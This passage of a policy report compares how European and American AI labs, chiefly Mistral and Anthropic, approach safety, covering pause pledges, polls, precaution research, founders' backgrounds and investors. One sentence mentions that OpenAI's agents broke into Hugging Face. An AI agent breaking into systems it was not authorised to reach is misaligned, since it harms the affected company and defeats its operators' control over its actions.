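Mensch's defence of military AI follows the same pattern as his advice to the French army. In May 2026 Pope Leo criticised the use of AI in warfare and called for international regulation to curb its development. Mensch replied that Europe's adversaries were already using AI, and that Europe needed its own capabilities as long as those adversaries posed a threat (Reuters, *Mistral rejects Pope Leo criticism of AI military use*, 2026). He said public anguish about AI was expected and that "we'll be fine".

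Mistral's military work would worry a pacifist, but the American labs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also sought to work with the military. Amodei rejects a complete halt because, he says, authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Mensch's reason for building military tools is similar, since both men think some rival is too dangerous to be left ahead. But Mensch also sees a danger in depending on American companies.

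### Words and conduct

In July, two months before the American companies called for restraint, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* described the findings of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

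A pause pledge is useful because a company makes it before it is tempted to keep going. The company names a danger, such as a model that could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and promises to stop if its models get close to that point. If the company can rewrite the promise when a model approaches the threshold, outsiders learn little from it.

Amodei's argument is a partial defence of the labs. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, so it might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to go first. That would explain why labs weakened their individual pledges and then asked for a collective one. The timing would also explain why others doubt them, since the labs asked for a waiver from competition law soon after loosening pledges they could have kept without it.

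The companies have taken some steps at their own expense. The day before Mensch's interview, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model didn't meet its safety standards. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Neither step proves that the companies' motives are pure, but cancelling a flagship model would be an expensive form of marketing. The cancellation also gives some support to the view that labs can exercise restraint without a joint agreement.

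In November Amodei moved closer to what critics such as Kersting wanted. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation covering risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the pace of frontier development, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A legislature can hear from Mistral before it writes a rule, whereas a private agreement among leading labs might leave Mistral out. But large companies lobby legislatures too, so legislation reduces the danger of capture without removing it.

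Amodei also conceded that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argued that a leader can pull other companies towards better safety practices. Anthropic therefore has a reason to stay ahead even as it asks for the race to slow. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders will find it difficult to weigh those sacrifices against how much Anthropic's success has sped up the field.

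Mistral's conduct matches its words more closely, mainly because it has promised less. It has no plans to slow development and intends to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year. In May it was aiming for 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030, partly to rent to other labs. On 6 October it released Mistral Large 4, trained with far more computing power than its predecessor. Two days later, Mensch said the company was only a few months from catching up with the American giants and again played down talk of an apocalypse, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

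Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but still had not published a safety framework two years later. Responding to its low grade from the Future of Life Institute, Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalised open models, which let businesses build in the safety controls they need. It also called "open, independently scrutinized models" a check on the power of a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

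This is a good argument for letting outsiders examine models, and open weights allow a closer look than paid access does. It is a weaker justification for the developer publishing so little itself. The public tests on which Mistral Large 3 did badly were also independent scrutiny, and researchers ran them on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI too.

### Does a firm's view depend on its place in the race?

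The simplest explanation is that companies want to slow down when they are ahead and speed up when they are behind. Abbou more or less said so on behalf of German firms, and it also fits Anthropic. Karpf (2026), an American critic of the plan, observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei was asking for the race to slow. A cynic might add that Amodei sees little sense in a pause in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead, but a great deal in slowing down now.

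But the theory's prediction is less clear than it first appears. A company that is behind should welcome a slowdown among the leaders, since it could use the time to catch up. Mistral would have reason to object only if the limits also applied to it, or if it expected them to apply as soon as it became a serious competitor. Brooks's complaint about thresholds suggests that some European firms expect this. Their opposition therefore depends on how they think the rules would work as well as how far behind they are.

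xAI may be a case of a follower that favours slowing down. Its models trail those of Anthropic and OpenAI, yet Musk sided with Amodei. This could be because xAI would benefit if its rivals waited, or because Musk has long warned about the dangers of AI. But posting three words of agreement cost xAI nothing, so they reveal little either way.

Meta is a better test because its competitive position changed. In mid-September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, distanced himself from a coordinated slowdown and said that each company should ensure that its own technology is safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He later argued that companies could pause over safety concerns and that demand would push them to make safe products (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). By 13 October, Meta's Muse models had reached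 the frontier, and Forlini's *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (2026) still described him as an accelerationist. Only a few weeks had passed, but joining the leaders evidently had not immediately made him want an industry-wide slowdown.

Nvidia leads the market for AI chips, and its chief executive also opposed slowing down. "Run as fast as you can," he said, in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). His view is an exception to the rule that leaders want to slow down, but one would expect it from a company that sells chips to all the competing AI developers.

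Some of the harshest criticism came from Americans who run no AI lab. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March and still advises President Trump on technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He preferred to rely on market pressure and product liability, and questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator. Hanley and Rao (2026), who approached the issue from the opposite direction as critics of corporate power, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. These critics share the Europeans' suspicion, but have no competitors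 to catch up with.

A company's product seems to predict its views at least as well as its place in the race does. Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face depend on people being able to download models, so rules designed around closed models threaten their businesses even if the companies never reach the frontier. Delangue's mixed position fits this too, since putting evaluators inside American labs would barely affect Hugging Face's business. But he also had an unusually good reason to want them, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into his company.

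Convictions may also have come before commercial interests. Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, before he co-founded Anthropic, and Mensch was comparing models to programming languages when Mistral had released only one model. People who fear AI may build companies that make caution a selling point, while those who regard it as an ordinary tool may give it away. A company's position would then match its leader's opinions even if neither had been chosen to suit the other.

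The European objectors can't settle the matter, because none of them leads in building general-purpose models. Mensch told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that he expected Mistral's next generation of models to close the gap "very significantly". If he is right, observers will soon be able to see whether Mistral still opposes joint limits when it would be one of the companies setting them.

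## Does a more cautious European culture explain the difference?

A firm's view of danger may depend on the society around it as well as on its product and competitive position. The usual cultural explanation works only if Europeans fear new technology more than Americans do, European founders and their staff share that fear, and their companies build more carefully as a result.

Polls suggest that Americans are more worried about AI than Europeans are, even though their governments' positions point the other way. The EU had already passed the AI Act when US Vice President JD Vance spoke to world leaders in Paris in February 2025. As the German Marshall Fund recounts, he told them that countries would get ahead in AI by building it, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

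### Are Europeans more worried about AI?

The best comparison comes from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), which reports surveys of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It also asked how much they trusted their own country, the EU and the United States to regulate AI effectively. The trust columns below count people who had "a lot" or "some" trust.

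| Country | More concerned (%) | More excited (%) | Trust own country (%) | Trust the EU (%) | Trust the US (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 10 | 44 | 43 | 44 |
| Italy | 50 | 12 | 37 | 42 | 32 |
| Greece | 47 | 10 | 22 | 38 | 37 |
| UK | 39 | 13 | 57 | 56 | 37 |
| Spain | 39 | 19 | 55 | 61 | 34 |
| Poland | 37 | 15 | 53 | 44 | 37 |
| France | 35 | 15 | 47 | 47 | 21 |
| Netherlands | 34 | 16 | 68 | 68 | 35 |
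| Hungary | 33 | 18 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Sweden | 31 | 22 | 55 | 54 | 25 |
| Germany | 29 | 17 | 70 | 71 | 33 |

Americans were as worried as Italians and more worried than everyone else in the table. The median for the nine EU countries is 35 per cent, 15 points below the American figure. The comparison is imperfect because Pew interviewed Europeans by phone between January and April 2025, while Americans answered the question about concern in June, online or by phone, and people sometimes answer differently online than they do to an interviewer. But another pollster, Mandate, found a similar difference. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons told Mandate that AI was already having a negative effect on society, against 35 per cent in seven continental countries.

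Europeans also probably don't share a single attitude that could explain the difference. Italy and Germany are 21 points apart, a wider gap than the one between the United States and the EU median.

These attitudes are not very stable either. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that 37 per cent of Americans were mainly concerned in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, similar to the shares in France and Poland in 2025. The figure jumped to 52 per cent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026. A 14-point rise in one year suggests a reaction to events more than a deep national trait. European opinion may also have changed since Pew's interviews.

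Two surveys suggest that Europeans and Americans support AI safety rules at similar rates. A 2026 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked whether AI should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety" even if developers faced some constraints. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports that 80 per cent agreed, while 15 per cent preferred as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety. Gallup put a similar choice to Americans. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules.

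The figures are identical partly by chance. Gallup's question included data security, which is popular, and the Eurobarometer question mentioned only "some constraints", which sounds mild. More balanced questions might lower both figures. YouGov asked people in seven EU countries to choose between effective regulation and free development. Support for regulation was highest in Spain, at 73 per cent, while between 11 and 20 per cent preferred free development (Euronews, 2025). Still, there is little sign that Americans want less regulation. In February 2026, 63 per cent of them thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey that February and March, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI,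 including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans.

The clearer difference is in whom people trust. About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trust both their own country and the EU to regulate AI, while Americans are almost evenly split about their own government. Worry seems to be lower where trust is higher. Germans trust the most and worry the least, while Italians and Greeks trust little and worry a lot. Within most of the countries, people who are excited about AI also trust regulators more. Germans may be calm because they think someone competent is in charge, or people who like AI may be more optimistic about everything connected with it. A single survey can't distinguish the two. If the first explanation is right, the public is calm because it expects the state to handle the risks, which gives founders no particular reason to be cautious.

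A narrower cultural explanation is more plausible: European opinion could explain why European firms advertise trustworthiness, without giving them any reason to test whether their models help with bioweapons. In a Eurobarometer survey, the most common concern holding people back from using AI was privacy or data protection, at 39 per cent, followed by inaccurate information, at 36 per cent, according to the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026). The Brussels Times adds that 82 per cent wanted the EU to depend less on foreign technology and that 58 per cent would switch to an EU-based digital provider even if it cost slightly more. People don't always pay what they tell pollsters they would, but a company with customers like these has good reason to talk about local servers and data control, as Mistral does.

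### Do founders share the public's fears?

Even a frightened public would affect a company's work only if its staff shared the fear or if customers or the law forced the company to act. No survey here covers AI founders, but there are reasons to doubt that they are as worried as the public. People who dread a technology seldom start companies to build it. Poushter and colleagues found that men, younger adults and people who had heard a lot about AI tended to be less worried than others, and AI companies hire heavily from all three groups.

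The contrast with America is greater among young people. Among Americans under 35, 47 per cent were mainly concerned about AI. The highest figure for that age group in any of the ten European countries was 34 per cent, in Italy. It was 25 per cent in France, 20 per cent in Germany and 18 per cent in Greece, although 59 per cent of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned. If startups absorb the attitudes of the young people around them, American startups should be more concerned about AI than European ones.

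Public statements by the best-known executives do not suggest that European AI companies are more cautious. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants frontier development to slow down, while Mistral's Arthur Mensch regards the fear of superhuman AI as close to religious. But a handful of outspoken chief executives are a poor sample. The founder of a hospital-software company in Lyon, for example, may be far more careful than any of them.

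Americans' anxiety about AI can't explain much about American companies either. Anthropic and xAI operate among the same worried public, yet their safety records are very different. The timing also fits poorly, because Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, two years before American concern jumped.

### Is Europe stricter about risk in general?

Many people who believe in European caution are thinking of food regulation as well as AI. Europe restricted genetically modified food and hormone-treated beef while Americans kept eating both, and the AI Act looks like the same caution applied to software.

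The best-known account of this difference is Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). Between 1960 and 1990, the United States usually regulated health, safety and the environment more strictly than Europe did. The Regulatory Review lists pesticides, car emissions, ozone-depleting chemicals and the approval of new drugs among the examples. This began to reverse around 1990, and Europe has been stricter since.

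*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener, Michael Rogers, James Hammitt and Peter Sand, disputes that there was any general shift. Its contributors worried that scholars were generalising from famous cases, such as genetically modified food. The book's main statistical study tried to avoid this by choosing cases at random. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) is an earlier version of that study.

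The researchers collected 11,992 risks from 403 published lists. Removing risks from other parts of the world and merging duplicates left 2,878, ranging from crime to construction, from which they picked 100 at random. For each one, they compared European and American law in every year from 1970 to 2004, scoring the year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. Two researchers scored the risks separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

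| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

Over the whole period, the average difference in strictness between Europe and the United States was close to zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after 1990, but by 2004 its lead was less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. Only five risks showed a complete reversal from a stricter United States to a stricter Europe.

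The method has weaknesses. The researchers found no regulation for 12 of the 33 "equal" risks, and scoring these as ties pushes the result towards no difference. They compared laws as written, without checking enforcement. They also gave every risk the same weight, so a minor workplace hazard counted as much as climate change.

Vogel replied that he had meant important risks caused by business. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) re-examined their sample and judged that business had caused at least 80 of the 100 risks. All five reversals were among those 80, so the share rose only to 6 per cent. On importance, they pointed out that smoking and fine-particle air pollution kill enormous numbers of people, and that the United States has been stricter than Europe on both since 1990.

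This is a good argument against the claim of a wholesale shift, but a weaker one against the more modest claim that Europe has become stricter on prominent new products sold by large companies. The two books agree about genetically modified food, beef hormones and chemicals, and AI has more in common with those than with most of the 2,878 risks. Vogel's cases could therefore better explain why Europe passed an AI Act first, even if they are a poor guide to regulation as a whole.

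But both books reject the view that fixed national attitudes to risk determine regulation, as Wiener and colleagues note. A naturally cautious culture can't easily explain why Europe was laxer than the United States on so many risks before 1990. The Scholars Strategy Network, summarising the case for a shift, gives political reasons: Republicans turned against regulation, three environmentally minded countries joined the EU in 1995, and American agencies came to need much stronger scientific proof before they could act. An earlier paper, *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002), tested differences in risk perception as one of five possible explanations and found that none fully accounted for the pattern.

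Adam Burgess, who reviewed both books, was inclined to side with Vogel anyway because precaution seemed so central to how Europe sees itself. Wiener and colleagues answered that a political identity isn't the same as a policy. Similarly, a company can sincerely think of itself as the responsible European alternative and still publish no safety framework.

### Where frontier safety came from

Professional culture may explain the difference better than national culture. The people who first worked on catastrophic AI risk formed their own small professional community, concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford and London.

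In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He at first hoped to build a superhuman AI quickly, then came to believe that such a machine would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to that problem. It moved to the Bay Area in 2005. The same year Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a much wider audience to the argument that a machine far more capable than people might pursue its goals at their expense and resist attempts to correct it.

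DeepMind's founders were close to this world from the start. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, wrote a doctoral thesis in Switzerland on machine superintelligence before meeting Demis Hassabis at University College London. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. That year, Legg and Hassabis used a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute to approach the American investor Peter Thiel, who became an early backer. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and paid for much of the early research on AI risk, also became an early backer. When the founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board as part of the deal.

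OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015, after two of its founders, Musk and Altman, had warned publicly about superhuman AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a Bay Area foundation that was turning AI safety into a paid career, gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's head joined OpenAI's board. Amodei, who had advised the foundation, led much of OpenAI's research before leaving to start Anthropic with several colleagues. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round.

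One research paper shows how closely the three companies were connected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) described a way to train an AI system by showing people pairs of short clips of its behaviour and asking which they preferred. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the system then learned to behave in ways that this model rated highly. Developers later used the same approach to teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Six people from OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the paper, including Legg, Amodei and Tom Brown, another future founder of Anthropic. Their co-author Jan Leike, a German then at DeepMind, later helped to lead safety research at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024. The lead author, Paul Christiano, later started the research centre from which METR, the outside evaluator, grew.

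Safety frameworks spread through the same circle. METR's founders helped to develop the idea, and Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required these frameworks at the time. Staff at each company knew the people doing the same job at the other two, could compare their work and could change employers if they were dissatisfied. DeepMind's framework is much more likely to have been a response to what researchers in San Francisco had just done than to British public opinion.

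### The Paris that produced Mistral

Mistral's founders trained in a different professional environment. France produces unusually strong mathematicians, and its public research institute, Inria, has long given software away, including scikit-learn, one of the most widely used machine-learning tools. Mensch did his doctorate in the Inria team where scikit-learn began. The other two founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from the Paris laboratory that Facebook, now Meta, opened in 2015. They worked there on the first Llama, the language model whose parameters Meta shared with researchers in February 2023. Two months later they and Mensch founded Mistral.

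Yann LeCun, the French scientist who led Meta's AI research for years, was the most influential figure in that laboratory's wider organisation. He repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatened human survival and argued that the greater danger was a few companies keeping the technology to themselves. Someone trained there would naturally see releasing a model as responsible and a long list of catastrophic-risk tests as a distraction, and Mistral has behaved much as one would expect from this background.

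Classifying labs by profession also fits Google DeepMind better than classifying them by country. DeepMind's score in the Future of Life Institute's index and its research on extreme risks put it alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. If European culture determined conduct, DeepMind should look something like Mistral.

Other companies fit this pattern less well. Mensch worked at DeepMind's Paris office for more than two years before founding Mistral, so working at a safety-minded lab clearly doesn't persuade everyone to share its concerns. Meta scored closer to DeepMind than to Mistral, even though LeCun's views were so prominent there. xAI is the hardest case to explain. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute's research programme in 2015 and has warned about AI for more than a decade, yet xAI did badly in the institute's index. A founder's fear of AI apparently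 makes little difference unless the company also hires people to act on it and lets them delay a release.

The three leading labs are also large and well funded, which could explain their safety work even if professional connections played no part. Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because Meta and xAI also spend enormous sums but have published far less research on extreme risks. An explanation based on professional background is easy to fit after the fact, because there are so few companies and their scores are already known. A fairer test would be a European lab that recruited its first researchers from the London safety community. If that lab still published no dangerous-capability tests, the result would count against the explanation.

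Outside the frontier labs, other professions matter more. The founders of Black Forest Labs came from academic research on image generation and had seen people use Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of real women, which probably helps explain why their company concentrates on that harm. At a startup selling software to hospitals, the habits of medicine probably matter most. An engineer who has spent years getting medical devices approved will expect clinical evidence and careful records, whether the job is in Lyon or Ohio.

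## Do investors explain the difference?

Even careful engineers need an employer who will pay for testing, and young companies usually pay for it with investors' money. Some people say impatient American investors push companies to cut corners, while others say American companies can afford safety work that poorer European rivals can't.

### How large is the funding gap?

The usual 2025 figures for venture capital in AI startups, by stage of growth, come from Prosus' *State of AI in Europe* (2026). The report uses data from Dealroom, a company that tracks startups. Prosus is a technology investor and wants more capital to go to European companies.

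| Stage | Europe ($bn) | United States ($bn) | US total as a multiple of Europe's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.6 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Breakout | 6.6 | 18.1 | 2.7 |
| Late | 11.6 | 141 | 12.2 |
| All stages | 21.8 | 164 | 7.5 |

Prosus's summary puts the late-stage gap at nine times, but the dollar amounts give twelve.

New companies raise fairly similar sums in the two regions, and Prosus counts about 900 new venture-backed AI companies a year in each. A large funding gap opens later, when companies want to train large models or expand around the world. So if investors explain a difference in safety, it should be small among new startups and large among frontier labs.

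The funding gap grew in 2026. The conference company HumanX's *European AI Startups Grab Record 55% of VC Capital* (2026), a press release about its report with the data company Crunchbase, says European AI startups raised $23 billion in the first half of the year, up from $10 billion a year earlier. But American AI companies raised $334 billion in the same six months, according to Stuart Hall's *Europe’s VCs and Regulators Have More in Common Than They Think* (2026), a commentary on the same report. Europe therefore raised about 7 per cent as much as the United States, down from 16 per cent six months before.

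OpenAI and Anthropic raised nearly two-thirds of the American money. Excluding those two, American companies raised roughly five times as much as European ones, which is still a large gap but a much less unusual one. British companies raised $12 billion of Europe's $23 billion, so companies in the EU, which the AI Act treats as domestic, raised at most about 3 per cent of the American total.

### Are European investors cautious about safety or about losing money?

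European investors seem to be slower than American ones. Alex Menn, a partner at the London venture firm Begin Capital, describes a fund that took 40 days to examine a one-year-old startup with barely 20 transactions a month. In *Europe's VCs must embrace risk*, Menn (2025) blames investors rather than the law, since American funds invest in European startups under the same rules. A long inspection might uncover a safety problem, but its purpose is to protect the fund's money.

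A July 2026 survey of 538 fund managers about AI, by the European Investment Fund (EIF, 2026), also suggests that the caution is mostly financial. Most thought access to capital was worse in the EU than in the United States, but for later-stage AI companies, 35 per cent saw too much money available and only 26 per cent saw too little. Just 4 per cent thought Europe's competitive advantage lay in foundation models, the large general models that Mistral and OpenAI build. These investors could fund more labs like Mistral but doubt that it would be profitable.

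The fund managers also said which criteria had become more important to them over the past two years. The largest increases were for revenue, the ability to grow, proprietary data, keeping customers and profitability. A product that keeps making dangerous mistakes would lose customers, so investors who use some of these criteria indirectly favour reliable products. But none of the criteria gives an investor a reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

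European investors are putting more money into local AI companies, though in fewer deals. According to the financial-data company S&P Global (2026), venture and private equity firms based in the EU invested $6.8 billion in these companies in 2025, 83 per cent more than the year before.

### How growth could squeeze out safety

The first argument against American capital is that high valuations put labs under pressure to release models quickly. An investor who buys into a lab at a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars makes a good return only if the lab becomes much larger. The lab therefore hires quickly, signs long contracts for computing power and plans its releases around the revenue it needs to pay for them. If a model spends another month in testing, it earns nothing during that month, but the lab still has to pay its bills. Managers under this pressure will tend to shorten the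 tests or interpret ambiguous results favorably, even if nobody orders the staff to be reckless.

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public includes $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who is very worried about AI, says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to improve AI. Dario Amodei wants governments to limit this same process. Anthropic may sincerely hold both positions, but its dependence on the process puts it in a bad position to judge when to stop.

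A European startup with a smaller funding round needs paying customers sooner. Businesses are often a better source of early revenue than consumers, and a bank or hospital will want to know how the software reached its answer, who can see the data and what happens when the software fails. The startup builds in records and human checks because it can't make the sale without them, and after a few such contracts reliability is part of the product.

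This is a plausible account of how some startups become careful, but it doesn't explain the difference between Europe and America very well. As interface found, healthcare and life sciences account for almost the same share of AI startups in the EU and the United States. American labs also seek business customers, despite having plentiful capital. S&P Global attributes Anthropic's rise past OpenAI in revenue to its focus on products for businesses, especially coding.

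Regulated customers don't always ask for safer models, either. The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, says Mistral was discussing a new cybersecurity model with European banks that couldn't use Anthropic's Mythos. The banks had a good reason to want such a model, because they wanted to find holes in their own systems before attackers did. But their demand gave Mistral a reason to build a model that was better at finding vulnerabilities, and therefore more useful to a criminal who got hold of it.

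### How wealth could pay for safety

The opposite argument is that safety work is expensive and much of its cost doesn't depend on a company's size or revenue. A lab that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon needs biologists, computing time and people who can build a realistic test. A rich lab can easily afford this, while a lab trying to catch up has to take the money from training its next model.

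Delaying or cancelling a model also harms a poorer company more. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September but had other successful models to sell. A smaller developer with one important release a year might lose its customers or fail to raise its next funding round if it cancelled that release.

The wealth of the leading labs fits this explanation. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Google can pay for DeepMind's research from its advertising revenue. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both score far above Mistral in the Future of Life Institute's index.

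But xAI is a serious exception. SpaceX paid $250 billion for it, according to S&P Global, yet xAI scored much closer to Mistral than to Anthropic. Lack of money could explain why Mistral runs fewer tests than Anthropic, but it is a poor excuse for publishing none or for having no safety framework.

### What surveys of startups found

There are too few frontier labs for a statistical test of either mechanism. Ordinary startups are more numerous, but the best study of them long predates ChatGPT. For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI startups between January and March 2021. They contacted 3,790 companies around the world and received 225 replies, a response rate of 6 per cent. Founders who cared about ethics may have been more willing to reply.

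The researchers asked whether each company had written principles for ethical AI and whether following them had ever required a sacrifice, such as turning down a customer, discarding training data or dismissing an employee. Fifty-eight per cent of the startups had principles, and more than half of those reported at least one such sacrifice.

Similar shares of European and North American startups had principles, at 58 and 61 per cent respectively. European startups were more likely to have turned down business or discarded data, while American ones were more likely to have looked for more diverse training data or trained staff to recognise their biases. These differences could be read as evidence of European caution or of American responsibility.

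The findings about investors are harder to interpret. Bessen and colleagues matched the startups to funding records. In regressions that adjusted for size and location, startups with institutional investors from a Series A round (typically the first substantial round after seed funding) or later were about 25 percentage points less likely to have ethical principles. Yet the paper's abstract says these startups were more likely to have them.

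The abstract relies on a model that combines whether a startup had institutional investors with whether it had raised money before the end of 2019. Among startups with earlier funding, those with institutional investors were about 31 percentage points more likely to have principles than those without. But adding up the coefficients shows that startups with both were still about 16 points less likely to have principles than startups with neither. At most about 40 startups in the sample had institutional investors. I wouldn't use this result to argue that investors make startups more or less ethical.

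Large technology companies seemed to matter more. Startups that shared data with one were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. A company like Microsoft may insist on certain standards before it shares data, or it may choose partners that already have them. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

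A follow-up survey, *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), found a more encouraging link with funding. It received 376 replies from 4,593 startups, mainly in the EU and the United States. Having an ethics policy was unrelated to funding, but startups that had made sacrifices, such as dropping data or refusing customers, went on to raise more venture capital. Investors may have rewarded them for this, or these may have been strong companies that could afford to refuse a customer and would have raised more money anyway.

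Employees, as well as investors, can push a company towards responsible promises. In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) compared the AI principles of more than 8,700 firms with the firms' job advertisements, research papers and patents. They argue that companies adopt principles partly because AI scientists want them and are hard to recruit. If so, a lab's employees may have more influence over its safety policy than its shareholders do.

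In November 2023, Responsible Innovation Labs, a coalition of founders and investors, published voluntary commitments on responsible AI for startups and the funds that back them (described by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, 2024). Signing commits an investor to consider the risks of a startup's product, which has some value, but it doesn't show that the investor ever asked a difficult question or turned down a profitable deal. An audit could show this by comparing the companies a fund accepted with those it rejected, and checking whether the fund's warnings changed any products.

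All this research concerns privacy, bias and similar parts of trustworthiness. A startup can refuse to sell face recognition to an authoritarian police force without having to consider whether its software might escape human control.

### Safety as a European selling point

Some European investors think that safety could become a commercial advantage. In January 2025, shortly after President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, a partner at Atomico and the head of the health-AI company Corti argued in *How Trump's reversal on AI safety has created an opportunity for Europe* (Connell and Cleve, 2025) that America's retreat had created an opening for European startups. They predicted that the winner would be the first company "to earn trust" rather than the first to market. Hospitals, banks and energy companies can't risk using unreliable AI, they reasoned, so as American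 suppliers relaxed their standards, these customers would turn to companies used to stricter rules.

Their best example is medical transcription, where general-purpose tools had reportedly invented parts of patients' records. They say a third of American healthcare workers who use AI for documentation spend up to three hours a week correcting its output. A hospital would have good reason to pay extra for a more accurate tool, even if it didn't care about regulation.

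However, the argument depends on a legal mistake. Connell and Cleve say that Trump's decision freed American vendors from the AI Act's safety standards, but the Act binds American companies that sell in the EU just as it binds Corti, and a US president can't change that.

Corti sells AI for healthcare, so it has as clear an interest in the conclusion as Atomico. That doesn't make them wrong, and people who invest their own money in a theory have at least some reason to believe it. But in their article they only predict that buyers will reward trust. They offer no evidence that hospitals choose the more reliable product or pay more for it.

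### American and European money in European labs

According to Prosus, more than half of the late-stage capital for European AI startups comes from abroad, mostly from the United States. If American investment made companies careless about safety, the European labs with the most American backing should be among the most careless.

The best-known cases don't follow that pattern. American investors led the funding rounds of Black Forest Labs, which says it commissioned an outside evaluation of its latest image generator. Mistral, which has a worse safety record, took its largest investment of 2025 from a group led by a Dutch manufacturer. The lead investor's nationality would have been a poor guide to which company had been more open about testing. However, Mistral also has American shareholders, and two companies are weak evidence.

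In September 2025, the chip-machine maker ASML led a €1.3 billion investment that valued Mistral at €12 billion, according to The Star. ASML is an industrial company whose customers depend on extremely precise equipment. Unlike an impatient venture fund, it doesn't need to sell its stake within a few years to repay anyone.

Mistral is a good place to check whether patient European investors like ASML make labs safer. Nine months after ASML invested, the Future of Life Institute found no safety framework there and no published tests for dangerous abilities. ASML may have used its influence on other matters, such as the reliability of the models it uses. It may also have had too little time or too small a stake to change much.

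European money can bring pressure to grow too. Mistral's valuation rose by about three-quarters in the year after ASML invested. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission launched and finances alongside private investors, helped lead the next funding round. Public investors want Mistral to become large enough to reduce Europe's dependence on American suppliers. They may be more patient about profits than a Californian fund, but at least as eager for Mistral to catch up.

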